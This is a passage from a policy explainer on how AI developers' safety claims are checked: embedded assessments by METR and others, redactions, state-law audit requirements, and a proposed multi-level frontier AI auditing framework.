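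Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR saw that evidence and published its conclusion, so readers are better off than if only Anthropic had seen it. The finding is also about the pace of AI research, so it doesn't confirm or undermine Anthropic's figures on hacking or refusals.

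OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because companies may adopt the coding agent before a warning is published. When a card cites an embedded assessor, a reviewer should ask what the agreed scope was and whether the assessor has published its own account.

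### Audits and what they would add

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explains any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

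The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer published, though the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. State officials receive the redacted report, so they, like the public, rely on the auditor's judgement for some of the evidence.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version doesn't require them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that a draft federal bill would license organisations to carry out audits, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

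A company can easily pass an audit against its own framework if that framework is vague. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which auditors would check a company's safety claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practices. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who makes safety decisions.

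The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly assess one system. At the second, they see more internal information and examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

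They also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. By that standard, an audit of a coding agent with no network access should stop counting as evidence once the developer turns network access on by default.

Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and these organizations could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to take seriously a risk the proposal raises, that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal recommends a separate body to hold auditors to account, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

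### When withholding detail is reasonable

Developers leave evidence out because it could help attackers or competitors. OpenAI made the argument about attackers for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic made the one about competitors for METR's evidence. The state laws accept some of these reasons and allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, which is partly why they argue for giving auditors access.

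A developer that redacts a required document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the laws require only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can leave something out without a redaction, so a card with no redactions may omit more than a card with several. A developer can help by listing the kinds of evidence it left out.

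Security is a poor reason not to say which safeguards the framework requires and whether they were running on the release date, just as it is a poor reason to withhold pass marks. Where secrecy is justified, a statement from an independent body would help, as it does under STREAM. The GPT-5.3-Codex card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone outside the company has read it.
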